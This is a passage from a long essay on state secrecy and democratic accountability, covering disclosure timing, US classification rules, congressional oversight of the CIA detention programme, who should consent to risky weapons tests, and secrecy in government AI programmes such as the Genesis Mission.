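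Courts have generally refused to treat illegality as a reason for disclosure. In 2012 a federal appeals court let the CIA withhold documents about waterboarding because it was an "intelligence method", whether or not it was legal. The United States had prosecuted waterboarding as a crime. Condon proposes that established illegality should normally compel disclosure, with exceptions only for the most pressing dangers to national security. If the illegality is alleged but unproven, the case for disclosure would strengthen as the allegation became more plausible.

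Under her proposal, people may need the secret documents to show that an allegation is plausible. The proposal also can't help with a deep secret, but it does address a real weakness in Gutmann and Thompson's scheme. If officials may hide all the details of a policy, they can hide the ones that make it illegal. Pozen accepts that a shallow secret may be highly objectionable because of what it conceals, and his proposal for disclosing legal interpretations would expose part of the problem. People who know the government's legal argument can challenge it without knowing who the next target is.

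### A standard for sufficient notice

These cases suggest a standard that people could apply to an actual announcement. Notice is specific enough if an ordinary citizen who reads it can tell:

1. what kinds of things officials may do, and to what kinds of people;
2. how serious the consequences could be, including after the immediate emergency;
3. what legal authority officials claim and what limits they accept; and
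4. what kinds of facts they are withholding, and why.

The notice may leave out names, places, dates and technical methods unless one of them would change the answer on any of the first three points. When the details come out, people who read the notice may be angry, but they should recognize the policy they read about.

The town's announcement of its unmarked patrols is specific enough if the town also states what officers may do when they stop a driver. Parliament's sabotage law is not specific enough to serve as notice of the later programme, because a person who writes to her sister abroad could not tell from the law that officers would read her letters. Cheney's remark fails on every point. For the Manhattan Project, the notice would have had to mention a weapon able to destroy a city, but it could have left out uranium, plutonium and the site in Tennessee.

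Officials would still have to guess which facts citizens care about, and they may guess in their own favour. They could reduce this risk by having opposition legislators approve the wording of the notice, since they have a reason to ask what it leaves out.

A more serious objection is that the standard requires the most information when disclosure is most dangerous. A notice about speeding patrols can be brief because little is at stake. A notice in 1943 that the United States was developing a bomb able to destroy a city would have met the standard, but it could have persuaded Germany to put more effort into building its own. Officials would have had to abandon the project, endanger it by giving notice, or continue without the public's authority.

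Pozen offers rules of thumb for officials who believe they can't tell outsiders about a policy. Secrecy is less objectionable if they have clear legal authority, face a crisis, pursue narrow and uncontroversial aims, would cause severe harm by disclosing the policy, and acknowledge it as fully and quickly as possible afterwards. There is a strong case that the Manhattan Project met the crisis and harm conditions, but its aim was not narrow, because the weapon would shape relations between states long after the war.

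A legislature can avoid part of the problem by debating a kind of danger before any particular project exists, as with a law on new diseases. It could decide in peacetime whether the government may develop weapons of mass destruction in secret, who must know, and when the secrecy must end. But this requires legislators to imagine the danger in advance, and very few could have imagined an atomic bomb in 1938.

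## Whether disclosure comes in time to matter

A law that lets a government develop weapons in secret must also specify when the secrecy ends. Gutmann and Thompson's fifth condition offers little guidance on this because it sets no date for the review. A government that opened its files after sixty years would meet the condition, even though nearly everyone involved would be dead by then.

### Bentham's argument for an end date

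Bentham wrote in his *Constitutional Code*, as Sagar quotes it, that for each secret "a point of time will be assignable" after which publicity can no longer do the harm that justified secrecy, while the benefit of publicity never ends. The town's police roster fits this argument well, because the March roster is no use to a speeding driver in December, but residents can still learn from it where the police cars went.

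He admitted that defence and foreign relations hardly allow such a date. A roster is out of date in a week, but a spy's name or a weapon's design may stay dangerous to reveal for decades, and nobody can say in advance how many. A safe date may still come, but a legislature can't write it into law without knowing when it will be. Bentham had some hope that elections would help, because he thought a legislature with more new members was less likely to prolong a secret after the emergency had passed. But new members can't open files that the executive controls, which was Sagar's complaint about declassification.

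Publicity has several benefits, and some of them can end long before the danger does, so Bentham's claim that the benefit never ends is also too simple.

### What late disclosure can still do

When disclosure is delayed, the public first loses the chance to correct the policy. Pozen thinks disclosure matters most before officials carry out a secret plan, while others can still influence it. He would call the CIA's plot to kill a prime minister a deep secret even if the public learned of it immediately afterward. He accepts that officials sometimes have to delay disclosure to keep a policy from failing, but they then lose outside advice while designing it. Objectors also find it harder to change a policy once it is under way, because officials have spent money and staked their reputations on it.

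Citizens can hold the officials responsible to account for much longer, because those officials may still have a career, a pension or a good name to lose. By then, though, the evidence may be gone. Sagar notes that officials destroyed incriminating documents during the Iran-Contra affair. He also points out that voters may be unable to punish an incumbent without giving up their preferred party, and that legislators who investigate the executive must keep working with it afterwards.

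Expecting disclosure can also make officials more careful beforehand. Certainty probably affects their behavior more than speed does. A minister who knows that her papers will open in five years has more reason to behave well than one who has heard that they might open next year. But she may respond by being careful about what she writes down. According to Sagar, officials in the Clinton administration wrote in code to avoid incriminating themselves. Record-keeping rules would help, but they can't ensure that informal conversations are written down.

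### The timing condition

Disclosure can lead to the correction of a policy only if

D + A < L

where D is the date of disclosure, A is the time people need to act on what they learn, and L is the last date on which anyone can still undo the policy. A includes the time it takes to understand the disclosure, argue about it, win a vote and get officials to carry out the result.

Let S be Bentham's date, the earliest date on which disclosure is safe. If officials wait until S, citizens can correct the policy only if S + A < L. If S + A is later than L, no date is both safe and early enough, so changing the time limit on the secret won't help.

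Suppose the town's police start searching cars for drugs on 1 March 2027 without the council's permission, and their annual report reveals this on 15 December. The council needs six weeks to meet, debate and stop the searches, so they end on 26 January 2028. The council could have stopped them at any time, so L never arrives and the condition holds. But because the report came so late, drivers were subject to searches for almost eleven months. If the police had reported on 30 June, the searches would have ended on 11 August. Even then, a driver who lost her job after a search might not get it back.

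Suppose the council is selling an old oak wood and keeps the whole contract secret so that rival bidders can't find out the lowest price it will accept. The sale closes on 20 May 2027, and the council publishes the contract that day. Residents learn that the buyer will start felling the trees on 1 June, but they need six weeks to act, which takes them to 1 July. The council disclosed the contract as early as it safely could, and residents still had no chance to save the wood.

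The council had two ways to avoid this. It could have announced the felling in March and hidden only the price, since different facts become safe to disclose at different times. Or it could have used the contract to bar the buyer from felling any trees before 1 August. The contract term would have worked even if the council had needed to hide the felling until the sale closed, because it moves L instead of D.

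Outsiders often don't know when the irreversible step will happen, and officials who fear interference can hurry to take it sooner. A legislature that relies on the timing condition therefore needs to set the earliest date for that step as well as the latest date for disclosure.

### How long American secrets last

Presidents, not Congress, set most American rules on classification. Executive Order 13526, which Barack Obama issued in 2009, was still in force in August 2025, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). Under the order, an official who classifies information sets a date or event for its release. The default is ten years if she can't identify an earlier date or event, but she can choose up to twenty-five if she thinks the information will stay sensitive. Historically valuable records lose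 their classification automatically at twenty-five years unless an agency has an exemption. Agencies can obtain further exemptions at fifty and seventy-five years only for information that the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel has approved.

Even the ten-year default is longer than two presidential terms. If officials classify a decision in a president's first week and keep to the default, voters can't read about it until she has left office. The default may be reasonable for protecting sources, but disclosure then comes too late for voters to correct the decision through an election.

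In fiscal year 2011, agencies set a classification period of ten years or less in 70% of their original classification decisions, according to infoDOCKET's *NARA’s Information Security Oversight Office Releases 32nd Annual Report to the President* (2012). But original decisions are a tiny share of the total. In fiscal 2016, officials made 39,240 of them and about 55 million derivative decisions, which reuse information that is already classified, according to infoDOCKET's *National Archives Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President* (2017).

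Automatic declassification does not guarantee that a record will be declassified after twenty-five years. Under an earlier version of the twenty-five-year rule, agencies could declassify an old record, exempt it, exclude it, refer it to another agency or delay the decision, according to a *Report to the President* (2005). In fiscal 2016, agencies examined about 102 million pages in automatic and other reviews and declassified about 44 million, or 43%.

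Referrals cause much of the delay. The National Archives can't declassify another agency's records, so it sends them back to that agency, which may send parts of them to several more. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (September 2026) says that this can hold up releases for decades, and proposes letting the Archives declassify old records in its custody. It also notes that the government hasn't published overall counts of classification decisions since fiscal 2017, because the agencies' data were so poor. That makes it hard to know whether the system as a whole is improving.

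In fiscal 2024, the appeals panel decided 14 appeals, closed another 44 without a decision and received 34 new ones, leaving about 1,200 waiting. At that pace, the panel would need about twenty years to clear the backlog even if nobody filed another appeal. LLRX's *Unlocking History* adds that the panel doesn't take appeals in order, so people who file them have little idea when they will get an answer.

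The 14 appeals covered 33 documents. The panel released 20 in full and 6 in part, which suggests that agencies often withhold records longer than they need to, although people probably appeal the more doubtful cases. The government had completely withheld one set of papers, on American involvement in Laos in 1961, until the panel released it in full more than sixty years after the events. The appeal's number, 2014-030, suggests that it had been pending for about ten of those years.

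Congress can order a faster review. The intelligence authorization law for fiscal 2022 required the Director of National Intelligence to "appropriately" declassify information about the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025). That wording left the director a good deal of discretion. In May 2026, the Public Interest Declassification Board, an advisory body that Congress created in 2000, was still asking for the release of records from the commission that had investigated the attacks, according to the board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026). The records were a 7,000-word summary of what presidents' daily intelligence briefings had reported about al-Qaeda and Afghanistan in the three years before the attacks, and seventeen interview transcripts, including those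 of the president and vice president. The board said that keeping them secret went against the commission's own stated wishes.

Better technology may shorten some of these waits by speeding up review, but it doesn't shorten the twenty-five years that come before review. In 2022, the State Department began using artificial intelligence to help review old diplomatic cables, and it had reviewed 450,000 of them this way by June 2024, according to the Information Security Oversight Office.

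### Sunsets, stages and triggers

A sunset clause can end either the secret or the policy. If it ends the secret, officials open the files on a fixed date. Anyone can check whether they have done so, but the same date applies to thousands of different records, and it will be too late for many of them.

A sunset clause makes a policy lapse unless legislators renew it. This gives opponents a date to prepare for, but it helps only if they know what the policy is. In May 2011 Congress extended section 215 of the PATRIOT Act for four years, while the bulk collection of telephone records under it was still secret. Snowden's disclosures began in June 2013, and when the section came up for renewal in June 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection. Congress could have ended it in 2011, but most voters had no reason then to ask for that.

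Staged disclosure suits policies whose parts become safe to reveal at different times. For example, the council could have announced the felling of the oak wood in March and the price in May. Officials may save whatever embarrasses them for the last stage, so someone other than the secret's keepers should approve the order of disclosure.

Release can also depend on an event, such as an agent's safe return from abroad. This fits Bentham's reasoning better than a fixed date does, because the secrecy ends when the danger ends. However, officials usually decide whether the event has happened, and some events, such as a treaty ending a war on terrorism, may never happen. An event trigger therefore also needs a final date, when the files open even if the event hasn't happened.

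A legislature could instead tie disclosure to the irreversible step. For example, it could forbid felling until sixty days after the council has published the plan. Officials who weren't ready to disclose the plan would have to postpone the felling, so residents would still have sixty days to object. Of these arrangements, this one best protects the chance to correct a policy, though it can't work for an act that depends on surprise.

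All these rules limit officials' freedom to choose when to release secrets, and that limit can be valuable even when officials want to release more. In July 2026 President Trump said he had told Bill Pulte, then acting Director of National Intelligence, to "declassify whatever you want", according to Mediaite's *Trump Reveals He told Acting DNI Bill Pulte to ‘Declassify Whatever’*. Trump expected Pulte to hold the job for only a month or two. A former official quoted in *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants* (DiMolfetta 2026) warned that careless releases could expose cyber tools, damage foreign relationships or get people killed. Members of both parties had already questioned Pulte's appointment because in his previous post he had pursued mortgage fraud allegations against some of Trump's opponents. An official with this much discretion can release what hurts a rival in time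 for an election and keep the rest secret.

### When nobody can undo the act

John Locke compared a people under an abusive ruler to passengers who gradually realize that they are on a slave ship bound for Algiers. Sagar cites the comparison to argue that citizens can respond to abuse without knowing every detail. But the passengers can respond only if they realize where they are going before the ship arrives.

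Irreversible acts are a serious problem for Gutmann and Thompson for a similar reason. If officials do something permanent before the review, the review can't stop them, which is the most important thing earlier scrutiny could have done. For example, no report published after Hiroshima could give Americans a say in the bombing.

This objection is weaker if citizens approved the policy beforehand and knew that it included the irreversible step. Residents who voted to sell the oak wood for timber can't complain that the felling took them by surprise, even if the council hid the price. The objection is strongest when officials treat the irreversible step as one of the details they may keep secret.

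Defenders of later review can answer that citizens can still vote out the officials responsible, prosecute them or ruin their reputations, and that officials who expect this may decide not to act. This threat can deter officials, but only if it is credible. Pozen cites the doctrine of "plausible deniability", under which the CIA planned covert operations so that the United States could deny its role if anyone discovered them. Officials who followed it had little reason to expect the public to judge them.

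A better answer is that a government may be able to reverse a policy even when it can't undo the acts carried out under it. The Senate committee that investigated the CIA's assassination plots published its findings in November 1975. In February 1976 President Gerald Ford issued an executive order forbidding political assassination by government employees. The committee's disclosure came too late to affect the plots, but in time to affect policy on future ones. This answer works for acts that a government might repeat, but not when a single act does most of the harm.

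Failing to act can also be irreversible. Suppose kidnappers will kill their hostages on Friday, and soldiers can rescue them before then only if the plan stays secret. If the government holds a public debate first, the hostages will die. Irreversibility alone therefore doesn't favour disclosure. Usually, though, a government that delays an irreversible act can still carry it out later.

To tell the cases apart, officials would have to say when it will be too late to act. If that date is later than D + A, and disclosure wouldn't itself ruin the plan, they can publish the plan, hear objections and still act in time. The soldiers can't do this, but the council could have, unless the buyer would have withdrawn over a two-month delay. Officials will be tempted to exaggerate the urgency, and citizens may be unable to check their claim at the time. Reviewers can later check whether the deadline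 was real, so officials should have to record it before they act.

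## Whose knowledge and consent count

Before a hostage rescue, a government can't hold a public debate about the plan, but it can tell a few legislators. Thompson considered this kind of arrangement in his 1999 article. As Chinen recounts, he saw two feasible options for policies that officials can never fully disclose. Trusted representatives could review the policy in private, or the public could debate it in general terms. Thompson thought neither usually provides adequate accountability.

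One reason to agree with Sagar is his objection that citizens can't tell whether overseers are doing their job. Another is that even a diligent overseer may have no standing to consent on everyone else's behalf.

### Why variety matters more than numbers

Pozen makes the best case for overseers. On his scale, a secret becomes shallower as more kinds of people learn of it. A secret that a range of officials evaluate on the public's behalf may therefore be less objectionable in law, policy, morality and democratic theory than one known only to a like-minded few, whatever they contain. Showing a town's patrol roster to one opposition councillor might do much more for residents than showing it to ten more police officers, because she will notice if the cars are always in her ward and has something to gain by complaining.

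Pozen considers Congress the natural place to find such people. Voters choose its members, who belong to rival parties and have the staff to examine a plan. Judges can check whether surveillance is legal, but they can't rule on most questions of policy. Officials in other departments can expose unlawful conduct and improve decisions, though he thinks they can never supply as much democratic legitimacy as legislators can.

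The Bush administration often kept secrets even from its own officials. For nearly two years, John Yoo was the only lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel who knew about the warrantless surveillance programme. The department refused to give its legal reasoning to the NSA, which ran the programme. The Secretary of State and the National Security Advisor learned from a news report that a five-member "War Council" had decided to try terrorism suspects before military commissions.

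*The Publicity Principle and State Secrecy* (Stirnimann) proposes, as a minimum safeguard, that officials who conceal something should have to answer to "another pair of eyes" outside the concealing authority. This would prevent a department from approving its own secrets. But an outsider who sees only what the department chooses to show her can judge only the department's account, so she also needs the power to demand files and the help of someone who understands them.

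### How citizens can judge an overseer

Citizens can often see how their representatives vote, even when they can't see the information behind the vote. Chinen suggests that a legislator should discount any claim she can't verify, and that voters should ask her to explain herself if she doesn't. Officials who expect this have to choose between sharing their evidence and risking losing the vote. He would apply the most scrutiny to decisions of national importance, such as going to war.

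The Senate's 2002 vote on Iraq shows how this might work. Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, had read the classified intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons. It contained about forty caveats, and two agencies disputed the claim that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. The public version was much more definite. Graham and four other members of his committee voted against the war, but he couldn't tell the rest of the Senate what the classified version said. By Chinen's standard, senators who had seen only the public version should have discounted it.

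His standard is useful because voters can apply it without learning the secret. It is harder to apply when a committee member privately assures a colleague that the claim is true, a problem Chinen raises but doesn't solve. Voters may also fail to enforce the standard. He cites a study by Mark Joslyn of Americans surveyed before and after the 1991 Gulf War. Most favoured peaceful means before the war, but afterwards most of those people remembered having favoured military action. People who misremember their own view may not punish a representative who was too trusting.

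Overseers are better substitutes for citizens when they inspect a policy the public has debated than when they consent to a new one. A councillor who sees the roster can confirm that the patrols cover every district, as residents asked. If the police also show her a plan to search cars for drugs, she can object, but her approval would not mean that residents had agreed to the searches. Legislators often agree to things on citizens' behalf, but usually in public, so citizens can respond at the next election. Citizens cannot respond to an approval that is kept secret from them.

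### The eight-leader rule

The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* sets the rules for telling Congress about covert actions. A covert action is an attempt to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without revealing the American government's role. The president must sign a "finding" that the action is important to national security, which can't authorize anything that violates the Constitution or a statute. Normally the president must report the finding to both congressional intelligence committees before the action begins.

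But in "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", the president may limit the report to the Gang of Eight, which consists of the two party leaders in each house and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee.

The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* traces the rule to 1980, when President Jimmy Carter did not tell the committees in advance about a failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. Senator Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, suggested that future presidents could tell a smaller group, so that at least somebody in Congress would know. Congress intended the rule for rare cases, and its sponsors expected the eight members of that group to decide when the full committees should hear. But the committees don't appear to have written any procedure for making that decision.

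The eight can't veto a covert action. They can raise objections with the president, and they can try to persuade the committees not to replenish the CIA's contingency fund, which usually pays for a covert action at first. But to persuade the committees, they would have to tell them about the action. Supporters of the rule say it protects sensitive operations while still involving Congress. Critics, according to the Congressional Research Service, say members can't take notes, consult their lawyers or discuss what they heard with committee colleagues.

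Congress tightened the rule in 2010. The president must now explain in writing why he is limiting access. He must tell the other committee members that he has given the eight a finding, and describe it in general terms. After 180 days he must either give all committee members access or explain to the eight why he still can't. He must also keep a record of which legislators heard about the finding and when.

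This is second-order publicity within Congress, because ordinary committee members learn that a secret exists and roughly what it concerns. But the description can be vague, since it has to fit the president's reasons for not telling them more. The explanation after 180 days goes to people who already know the secret, and the president can submit another one every 180 days. He can also give no one advance notice, but he must then inform the full committees "in a timely fashion", a phrase the U.S. Code doesn't define.

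Presidents also notify the group about military action they don't intend to hide. According to Mint's *What is the Gang of Eight?*, the White House said the Secretary of State had telephoned the eight before the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, and had reached seven. The Speaker of the House said they had received a detailed briefing earlier that week. A briefing gives legislators time to object, but a telephone call may only tell them what the president has already decided.

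### The CIA's secret prisons

On 17 September 2001, President Bush signed a secret covert action document that allowed the CIA to capture and detain suspected terrorists. The document didn't mention interrogation, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's study of the programme, whose summary appeared in December 2014. In August 2002, the CIA began using waterboarding and other coercive techniques on a prisoner, Abu Zubaydah. It told the leaders of the two intelligence committees about the techniques the following month.

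The table uses the study's figures to show how slowly knowledge of the programme spread.

| Date | Who learned about it | What had already happened |
|---|---|---|
| September 2002 | Leaders of the two intelligence committees | The CIA had used the techniques on Abu Zubaydah |
| September 2003 | Secretaries of State and Defense, in detail | The programme had run for over a year |
| April 2006 | President Bush, about specific techniques, according to CIA records | 38 of the 39 prisoners known to have undergone the techniques had done so |
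| September 2006 | The rest of the Senate committee; the president also acknowledged the programme publicly | 117 of the 119 known prisoners had entered CIA custody |

The entry for Bush is doubtful, since he wrote in his memoirs that he had approved the techniques in 2002.

The early briefings went to four legislators rather than eight. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) describes a "Gang of Four" practice, which has no basis in statute, for sensitive intelligence work other than covert action. It isn't clear which rules applied to the CIA programme. Secrecy News reports that Dennis Blair, while awaiting confirmation as Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate committee that the programme had not been a covert action and that officials should not have used the eight-leader procedure. Legislators who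 did not know about the programme could hardly have raised this objection while it was running.

The briefings seem to have changed very little. Graham asked for more information, but according to the study, the CIA didn't provide it and noted internally that he would soon leave the committee. In February 2003, Jane Harman, the senior Democrat on the House committee, wrote to the CIA's general counsel. She asked whether the president had approved the techniques and advised the agency not to destroy its interrogation videotapes. The CIA destroyed them in 2005, and her letter wasn't public until 2008.

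In its June 2013 response, the CIA admitted some errors in what it had told Congress but denied that it had systematically or intentionally misled anyone. It also said the White House had decided how few legislators to tell. The committee's staff had reviewed more than six million pages of records but had not interviewed CIA officers, and most of the committee's Republicans rejected the study's main conclusions. The dispute over the agency's intentions is therefore hard to settle, but both sides agree that the CIA used the techniques before it briefed any legislator about them.

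Members of Congress and the CIA have disagreed about what happened in the briefings. Nancy Pelosi, who attended one for the House committee in September 2002, later said that the CIA had told her it was not using waterboarding. According to the CIA's records, it had described the techniques it had used. The agency also told Graham that it had briefed him on four dates. He checked his notebooks and found that three of the meetings had not taken place, and he said the CIA then accepted this. The record that Congress has required since 2010 would help settle a dispute like Graham's but probably not one like Pelosi's, because it only has to show who was told about a finding and when.

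Congress did more once knowledge of the programme had spread. In December 2005, after leaks to newspapers, it banned cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment of detainees. By February 2008, less than eighteen months after the rest of the Senate committee first heard about the techniques, both houses had voted to limit the CIA to the interrogation methods in the army's published manual, but Bush vetoed the bill. Congress enacted a similar limit in November 2015, within a year of the study's publication. This suggests that wider knowledge mattered, although control of Congress had also changed hands and fear of another attack had probably faded.

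Giving Congress more documents would not have been enough. Chinen cites figures showing that in 2004, while the prisons were operating, Congress received about 4,000 CIA publications and about 1,000 intelligence briefings. Pozen would let legislators bring staff with security clearances to the most restricted briefings, which he considers the simplest and most important reform. He also suggests rotating the group's membership, or having officials repeat a briefing for other legislators on request. These changes might have given Graham and Harman some allies.

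### People outside the electorate

Many of the people the CIA programme harmed most could not vote in American elections. Khaled El-Masri, a German citizen, said the CIA had taken him from Macedonia to Afghanistan and had detained and mistreated him there. In 2007, an American appeals court dismissed his lawsuit because a trial might reveal state secrets. According to Chinen, the court relied on a classified CIA declaration that El-Masri could not read. It also held that his personal interest must give way to "the collective interest in national security".

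Chinen replies that unlawful treatment concerns more than the victim, because a whole country has an interest in whether its government obeys the law. That gives Americans a good reason to care about the case, but El-Masri would have had the same complaint even if every American had been content for the government to break the law.

Pozen says governments owe foreigners less information than they owe citizens, even when a policy harms the foreigners more directly. This follows if officials answer to the people who gave them their power, since El-Masri had given the American government no power. Covert action law similarly forbids covert actions intended to influence American politics but allows those intended to influence politics abroad. Governments could still owe foreigners some information, though.

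The philosopher Robert Goodin gives outsiders a much stronger claim in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). He defends the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A democracy can't decide by vote who its voters should be, because somebody must already have decided who may vote on that question.
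2. The usual answers are shared territory, history or nationality. These matter mainly because people who share them tend to affect one another's interests.
3. Affected interests are therefore the real basis for including people, and borders are only a rough approximation.
4. It won't do to include only those whom the decision actually affects, because nobody knows who they are until the vote is over.
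5. A democracy should therefore include everyone whom any possible decision could affect.

An example illustrates the fourth step. Suppose a town council is deciding whether to send lorries through a neighbouring village. The villagers plainly needed a say if the council votes yes, but they may seem not to have needed one if it votes no, because life in the village stays the same.

Goodin accepts that his conclusion would give almost everybody in the world a vote on almost everything. Since no world electorate exists, he considers alternatives, such as limiting what states may do to outsiders or making states compensate them. El-Masri received something like this compensation in 2012, when the European Court of Human Rights held Macedonia responsible for its part in his treatment and awarded him €60,000.

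The principle seems too broad, however. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a woman with four suitors. Her choice of husband will greatly affect all four men, but none has a right to vote on it. The principle also fits badly with any policy that depends on surprise. A hostage rescue greatly affects the kidnappers, but consulting them would warn them. Defenders of the principle would have to explain why some affected people have no claim to be consulted.

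A rival view, often called the all-subjected principle, gives a say only to people a state rules. The political theorist Robert Dahl held that a democracy must include nearly all adults who are subject to its laws. On this view, a government owes people a vote in return for making them obey. This explains why citizens have a special claim, but others may have one too. If El-Masri's account is right, the United States controlled him more completely than it controls any voter, though a court hearing would probably have helped him more than a vote. A private AI company rules nobody, so this principle alone would give outsiders no say over what it does.

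The two principles differ on who should have had a say in Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. The bomb exploded with the force of about 15 million tons of TNT, although its designers had expected about 6 million. Radioactive ash fell on islanders and on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat outside the announced danger zone. The United States governed the islands on behalf of the United Nations, but the islanders could not vote in American elections. The all-subjected principle would have given a say to the islanders but not the fishermen, while the all-affected principle would have included both.

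Both groups could have asked for an accurate warning as well as a say in the test. The fishermen had as strong a claim to that warning as the islanders, because the ash was just as dangerous to them. A government can reasonably tell its citizens more than it tells foreigners about how it makes decisions, but it is harder to justify giving foreigners less warning of a danger to their lives.

### Could a nuclear bomb ignite the atmosphere?

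In the summer of 1942, physicists met in Berkeley to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the heat of an explosion might set off nuclear reactions in the nitrogen of the air. If each reaction released enough energy to start others, the burning could spread around the world. His colleague Hans Bethe did the calculations and concluded that this wouldn't happen.

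Teller later wrote up a fuller calculation with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, in a secret Los Alamos report called *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946). They compared the energy that hot air would lose, mostly as radiation, with the energy that reactions between nitrogen nuclei would produce:

safety factor = energy lost ÷ energy produced

Burning can sustain itself only if this ratio falls below 1. They deliberately assumed that nitrogen reacts very easily, which made ignition look more likely than it probably was. Even so, the ratio never fell below about 1.6, and it got that low only at temperatures above a hundred billion degrees, roughly a thousand times hotter than a fission bomb. They also identified another source of energy loss that would make a chain reaction impossible. They still called more work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked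 a satisfactory experimental basis.

The report is dated August 1946, more than a year after the first nuclear test, so it doesn't show exactly what the scientists had calculated before the test. Historians depend largely on memoirs and interviews for that. Robert Serber, who attended the Berkeley meeting, recalled that Bethe had quickly disposed of the problem. But Robert Oppenheimer, who led the meeting, mentioned it to Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. According to Serber, the problem then got into a document that went to Washington, and officials kept asking about it. Just before the test in July 1945, the physicist Enrico Fermi annoyed General Groves by offering to take bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. The question was well known inside the project, but most of the legislators who funded the project didn't know about it.

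According to a popular story, the scientists agreed to accept a risk of three in a million. The story comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 after interviewing Compton. She reported that he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the earth had been higher than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Bethe rejected the story and said that ignition had been impossible, not merely improbable. The 1946 report doesn't support Buck's figure either. It gives a ratio of energies, which can't be converted into a probability without an estimate of how likely the calculation is to be wrong. Compton gave no number in his book *Atomic Quest* (1956). He wrote that he and Oppenheimer had agreed that the bombs must never be made unless the scientists firmly concluded that the bombs could not ignite the air or the sea.

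Suppose, though, that the risk really had been three in a million. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, about 140 million of them in the United States. The expected number of deaths would have been about 6,900, including about 420 Americans. Even a unanimous American referendum would have given only about 6% of the people at risk a say.

Many foreigners wanted the United States to win the war, and some would probably have accepted such a small risk. But defending the test on that basis relies on the imagined consent that Gutmann and Thompson reject. The fear of a German bomb could no longer justify the test either, because Germany had surrendered two months earlier.

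Several governments might also have taken the same risk. Albert Speer, Germany's wartime armaments minister, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not assure him that a nuclear reaction would stay under control. If each government may accept a small danger to the whole world, the total danger grows with the number of governments that do so.

Bethe was very probably right that there was no risk, in which case nobody needed to consent to one. But somebody still had to decide that the calculation was reliable, and the people who decided were working on the bomb. Weapons scientists in the same small, secretive field later made a serious mistake on a different problem, when they misjudged how one form of lithium would behave in the Castle Bravo test. Physicists outside the project could have checked the ignition calculation without learning when or where the test would take place.

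The United States gave Britain a veto over using the bomb and still kept the secret. In August 1943, Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, secretly agreed that neither country would use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. Britain gave its consent in July 1945. The agreement did not cover the dangers of testing, and the British public knew no more than the American public did.

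Chinen explains that Thompson conceded second-order publicity doesn't work for policies whose controversial part is specific to one decision, can't be revealed without undermining the policy, and has irreversible effects. If the bomb had a real chance of igniting the atmosphere, that risk would have been specific to the bomb and its effects irreversible. Publishing the question might also have revealed to Germany what the United States was building.

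Americans could still have protected people abroad without consulting them. Congress could have passed a general law forbidding any weapons test unless independent scientists had found no credible way for it to cause a worldwide disaster. A country has every right to restrict itself in this way. But if those scientists had reported a real chance of ignition, Americans could not have accepted that risk on behalf of the rest of the world, even by a vote. Someone who believes that only a state's subjects should have a say might argue that foreigners had no right to vote on the test. Even so, those foreigners could object to being put in danger, and American approval would not have answered that objection.

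## Secrecy in frontier AI: proposals, practice and disclosure rules

People who want a government to build very powerful AI often compare the effort to the Manhattan Project. They usually mean its speed and budget, but the comparison also raises the question of whether they want its secrecy.

### Calls for a new Manhattan Project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction of such a project in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He thought companies could plausibly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, by 2027. He expected the US government to be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, with a few hundred researchers at a secure site, mainly because he thought the companies guarded their training methods and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) so badly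 that China could steal them.

That is a good reason to secure weights and methods, but a much weaker reason to hide the project itself, since a spy who knows the project exists must still get past its security to steal them.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal. Its first recommendation was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, with long-term contracts for AI and data-centre companies. The recommendation concerned funding and priority rather than secrecy. Congress would have known what it was paying for, unlike most of the legislators who funded the original Manhattan Project.

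### The Genesis Mission

President Donald Trump used the same comparison in the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), an executive order of 24 November that created a programme "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The programme's stated aim is narrower than AGI. The Department of Energy is to train models on the government's scientific data and build AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) to test hypotheses and speed up research.

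Much of the Genesis Mission's work is public. A year after its launch, the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) reported 297 research projects across 369 institutions and a list of 33 scientific challenges.

Some of the Genesis Mission is classified. Seven of its first 26 challenges concerned nuclear weapons and national security, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* (2026), and the programme will use AI to search old records that include the results of classified weapons tests. The challenges added in July 2026 included designing weapons components faster with AI agents, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American nuclear weapons, asked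 companies what they could offer for classified AI development. It said it wanted "self-improving AI models for advanced physics and engineering", which could mean models that retrain on new simulation results or something far more ambitious. FedScoop also found in federal spending records that Amazon's cloud business had received $10 million for a "Genesis Demonstrator" in a classified cloud.

A citizen can therefore find out that Genesis includes classified work, roughly what it concerns and, in one case, what it costs, but not what the classified models can do. These are fairly shallow secrets, although she would have to read procurement records to learn about some of them.

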